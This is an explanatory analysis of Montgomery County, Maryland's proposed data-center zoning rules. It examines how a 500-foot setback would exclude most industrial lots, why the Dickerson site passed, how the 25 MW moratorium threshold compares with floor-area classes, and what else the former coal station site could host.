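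The land is divided among 896 properties. They average 3.57 acres, but the two big sites raise that figure, and the median is one acre. Clements cited a national average of 224 acres for data centers, twice the size of the Dickerson campus. A developer could buy several adjoining lots, but the planners noted that even whole blocks of industrial zoning are fairly small.

In their January letter, published by the Montgomery County Council, the zoning measure's sponsors said they had drawn on practices in Frederick and Prince George's counties. Those counties have much larger industrial tracts than Montgomery, which may be one reason the sponsors' standards suited so few properties there.

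### The 500-foot setback

The extra 500 feet in the January measure would have applied to each setback on property bordering a residential, rural residential or commercial/residential zone.

If a square industrial lot has homes on all four sides, the extra 500-foot setbacks on opposite sides take up 1,000 feet, so a lot 1,000 feet square, or about 23 acres, has no room for a building. The ordinary setbacks are added to this. Atmosphere's petition lists them as 10 feet at the front, 30 at each side and 52.5 at the rear. With those included, the lot would have to be larger than about 26 acres to fit any building.

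The table applies the same setbacks to square lots of different sizes.

| Lot size | Length of each side | Room left for buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 acre, the median industrial property | 209 feet | None |
| 10 acres, about the size of the Silver Spring data center's site | 660 feet | None |
| 30 acres | 1,143 feet | About 6,700 square feet |
| 44 acres | 1,384 feet | About 104,000 square feet, enough for an average data center on one floor |
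| 110 acres, the size of the Dickerson campus | 2,189 feet | About 29 acres |

A property with homes on only one side might still have needed larger setbacks on every side, because the measure would have increased "each" setback. Even if the county had applied the extra 500 feet only on the side facing the homes, most lots would have been too small. Industrial properties bordering one of the listed zones average 4.16 acres, and a square lot of that size is about 426 feet across.

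The planners identified 264 such properties, 30 percent of the total, and thought few if any had room for the setback. They also tested two broader versions. One would include properties across a narrow road from one of the listed zones, raising the number to 398. The other would keep data centers 500 feet from any residential zone, whether or not the properties touch, and would affect all or part of 703 properties and 1,261 acres.

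Subtracting those 1,261 acres from the county's industrial land leaves 1,950. This may be the source of the Action Network letter's claim that the measure would open about 2,000 acres to data centers. But nearly a third of the 1,950 acres is at Dickerson and Travilah, if both sites are outside the 500-foot zone, as the planners' percentages imply. Much of the rest is in lots that might hold a small data center but not a large campus.

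### Why did Dickerson pass in January?

Dickerson would have avoided the extra setback because the January measure did not list agricultural zones. The farms around Terra's tract are in the AR zone, which the ordinance classes as agricultural. Wallace and Cirner told the council that the project met the proposed setback, and they appear to have been right, even though the petition shows a front setback of 10 feet.

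A 500-foot minimum distance from any house would not have excluded the campus either, since the nearest house is almost half a mile away. But the January text left a gap at other sites, because it would have required the extra setback from an apartment building in a mixed-use zone but not from a farmhouse in the AR zone.

MoCo Monitor's *ZTA 26-01 Would Limit Data Centers to Industrial Zones* (2026) mentions one or two possible hyperscale sites. Dickerson is almost certainly one of them. Travilah is the most likely second site, but a data center there would have to compete with the quarry for land.

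The siting rules would have excluded large data centers from nearly all of the county while leaving Dickerson available, which helps explain why Atmosphere supported the rules. The July ban made Dickerson unavailable but changed little for most other industrial properties, which were already too small or too close to homes for a large campus.

In their July memo, Fani-González and colleagues gave the need for more time as their reason and did not mention Dickerson. The council did not base its decision on a finding that the site was unsuitable, and the permanent rules could make it eligible again without contradicting the memo.

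### Does the 25 MW threshold replace size classes?

The planners wanted the setback to depend on a data center's size, using their three floor-area classes. They considered 500 feet a good starting point for the largest class and recommended shorter distances for the others. Taylor (2026), in *Testimony ZTA 26-01*, proposed using size to decide whether a data center belonged in a heavy or a lighter industrial zone.

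The council's threshold is based on electricity demand instead, and the two methods can classify the same building differently. A 200,000-square-foot building reaches 25 MW at 125 watts per square foot, a 100,000-square-foot building at 250, and a 25,000-square-foot building at 1,000.

A compact AI data center that uses a lot of power could therefore be medium-sized under the planners' classes but too large under the July ban. A large building with older equipment could be in the planners' largest class and still fall below the council's 25 MW threshold. The 214,000-square-foot Silver Spring data center would cross that threshold at about 117 watts per square foot.

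Electricity demand is a better guide than floor area to a data center's effects on the grid, cooling needs and number of generators, but floor area better indicates how much land it takes and how it looks to neighbors. For a temporary ban aimed at projects like Dickerson, the 25 MW threshold works well enough.

The electricity threshold does not separate buildings by size, as the planners' classes do. A 24 MW building and a small server building both fall below it, but the larger one might need a much longer setback. The permanent rules could use floor area to determine setbacks and screening, and electricity demand to determine the requirements for energy, cooling and noise.

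### What else could go on the site?

The ban leaves Dickerson's heavy industrial zoning in place, so Terra could still propose other industrial uses. Battery storage is the furthest along, because Byrne approved it in 2024 on up to about 41 acres. Batteries suit the site well because they can use the transmission lines without taking cooling water from the river, and they need few workers.

The site could also hold solar panels. Terra's 2024 plan would have disturbed about 178 acres, all zoned industrial. Panels covering that area could produce roughly 30 to 50 MW in strong sun, far less than the coal station did. A gas-fired power station could use more of the lines' capacity, but it would need state approval and would bring back some of the pollution that ended when the coal station closed.

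Factories and warehouses might employ more people than a data center, but they would send more trucks along Martinsburg Road, where the county's rustic road rules limit widening and other changes. The rail line could carry some of the freight. Flooding and the limits on digging in the old coal yard would also restrict where the buildings could go.

In their 2024 report, the planning staff expected Terra's project to bring fewer workers and less truck traffic, noise, light and pollution than they associated with traditional heavy industry. They did not have a detailed design to judge, so the comparison is rough. But keeping the data centers out would not guarantee a quieter use of the site.

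The river, the canal and the old whitewater channel could also make part of the site suitable for recreation. Someone would first have to buy or lease the land and decide what to do with the 11-story station building.

The county does not appear to have published its own plan for the property since the station closed. The closest thing to one is Terra's 2024 layout, which the company drew up to get approval for its own project. Elrich's draft recommendations included an option to set a preferred location for data centers through zoning. The climate coalition CCMC, replying to the draft, strongly supported limiting data centers to existing industrial zones but wanted every project to go through conditional use review.

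During the moratorium, the council could ask the Planning Board to prepare an amendment to the 1980 plan for the Dickerson land. The amendment could keep the site open to industry, favor energy storage, or recommend rezoning the land for farming or parks. Rezoning would be the most direct way to keep industry out of this part of the Reserve, but it would probably cost Terra much of the land's value and could lead to a lawsuit. Any amendment would let residents and the landowner debate the whole site, including what happens to the old station and the riverbank, which a countywide rule on data centers cannot settle.
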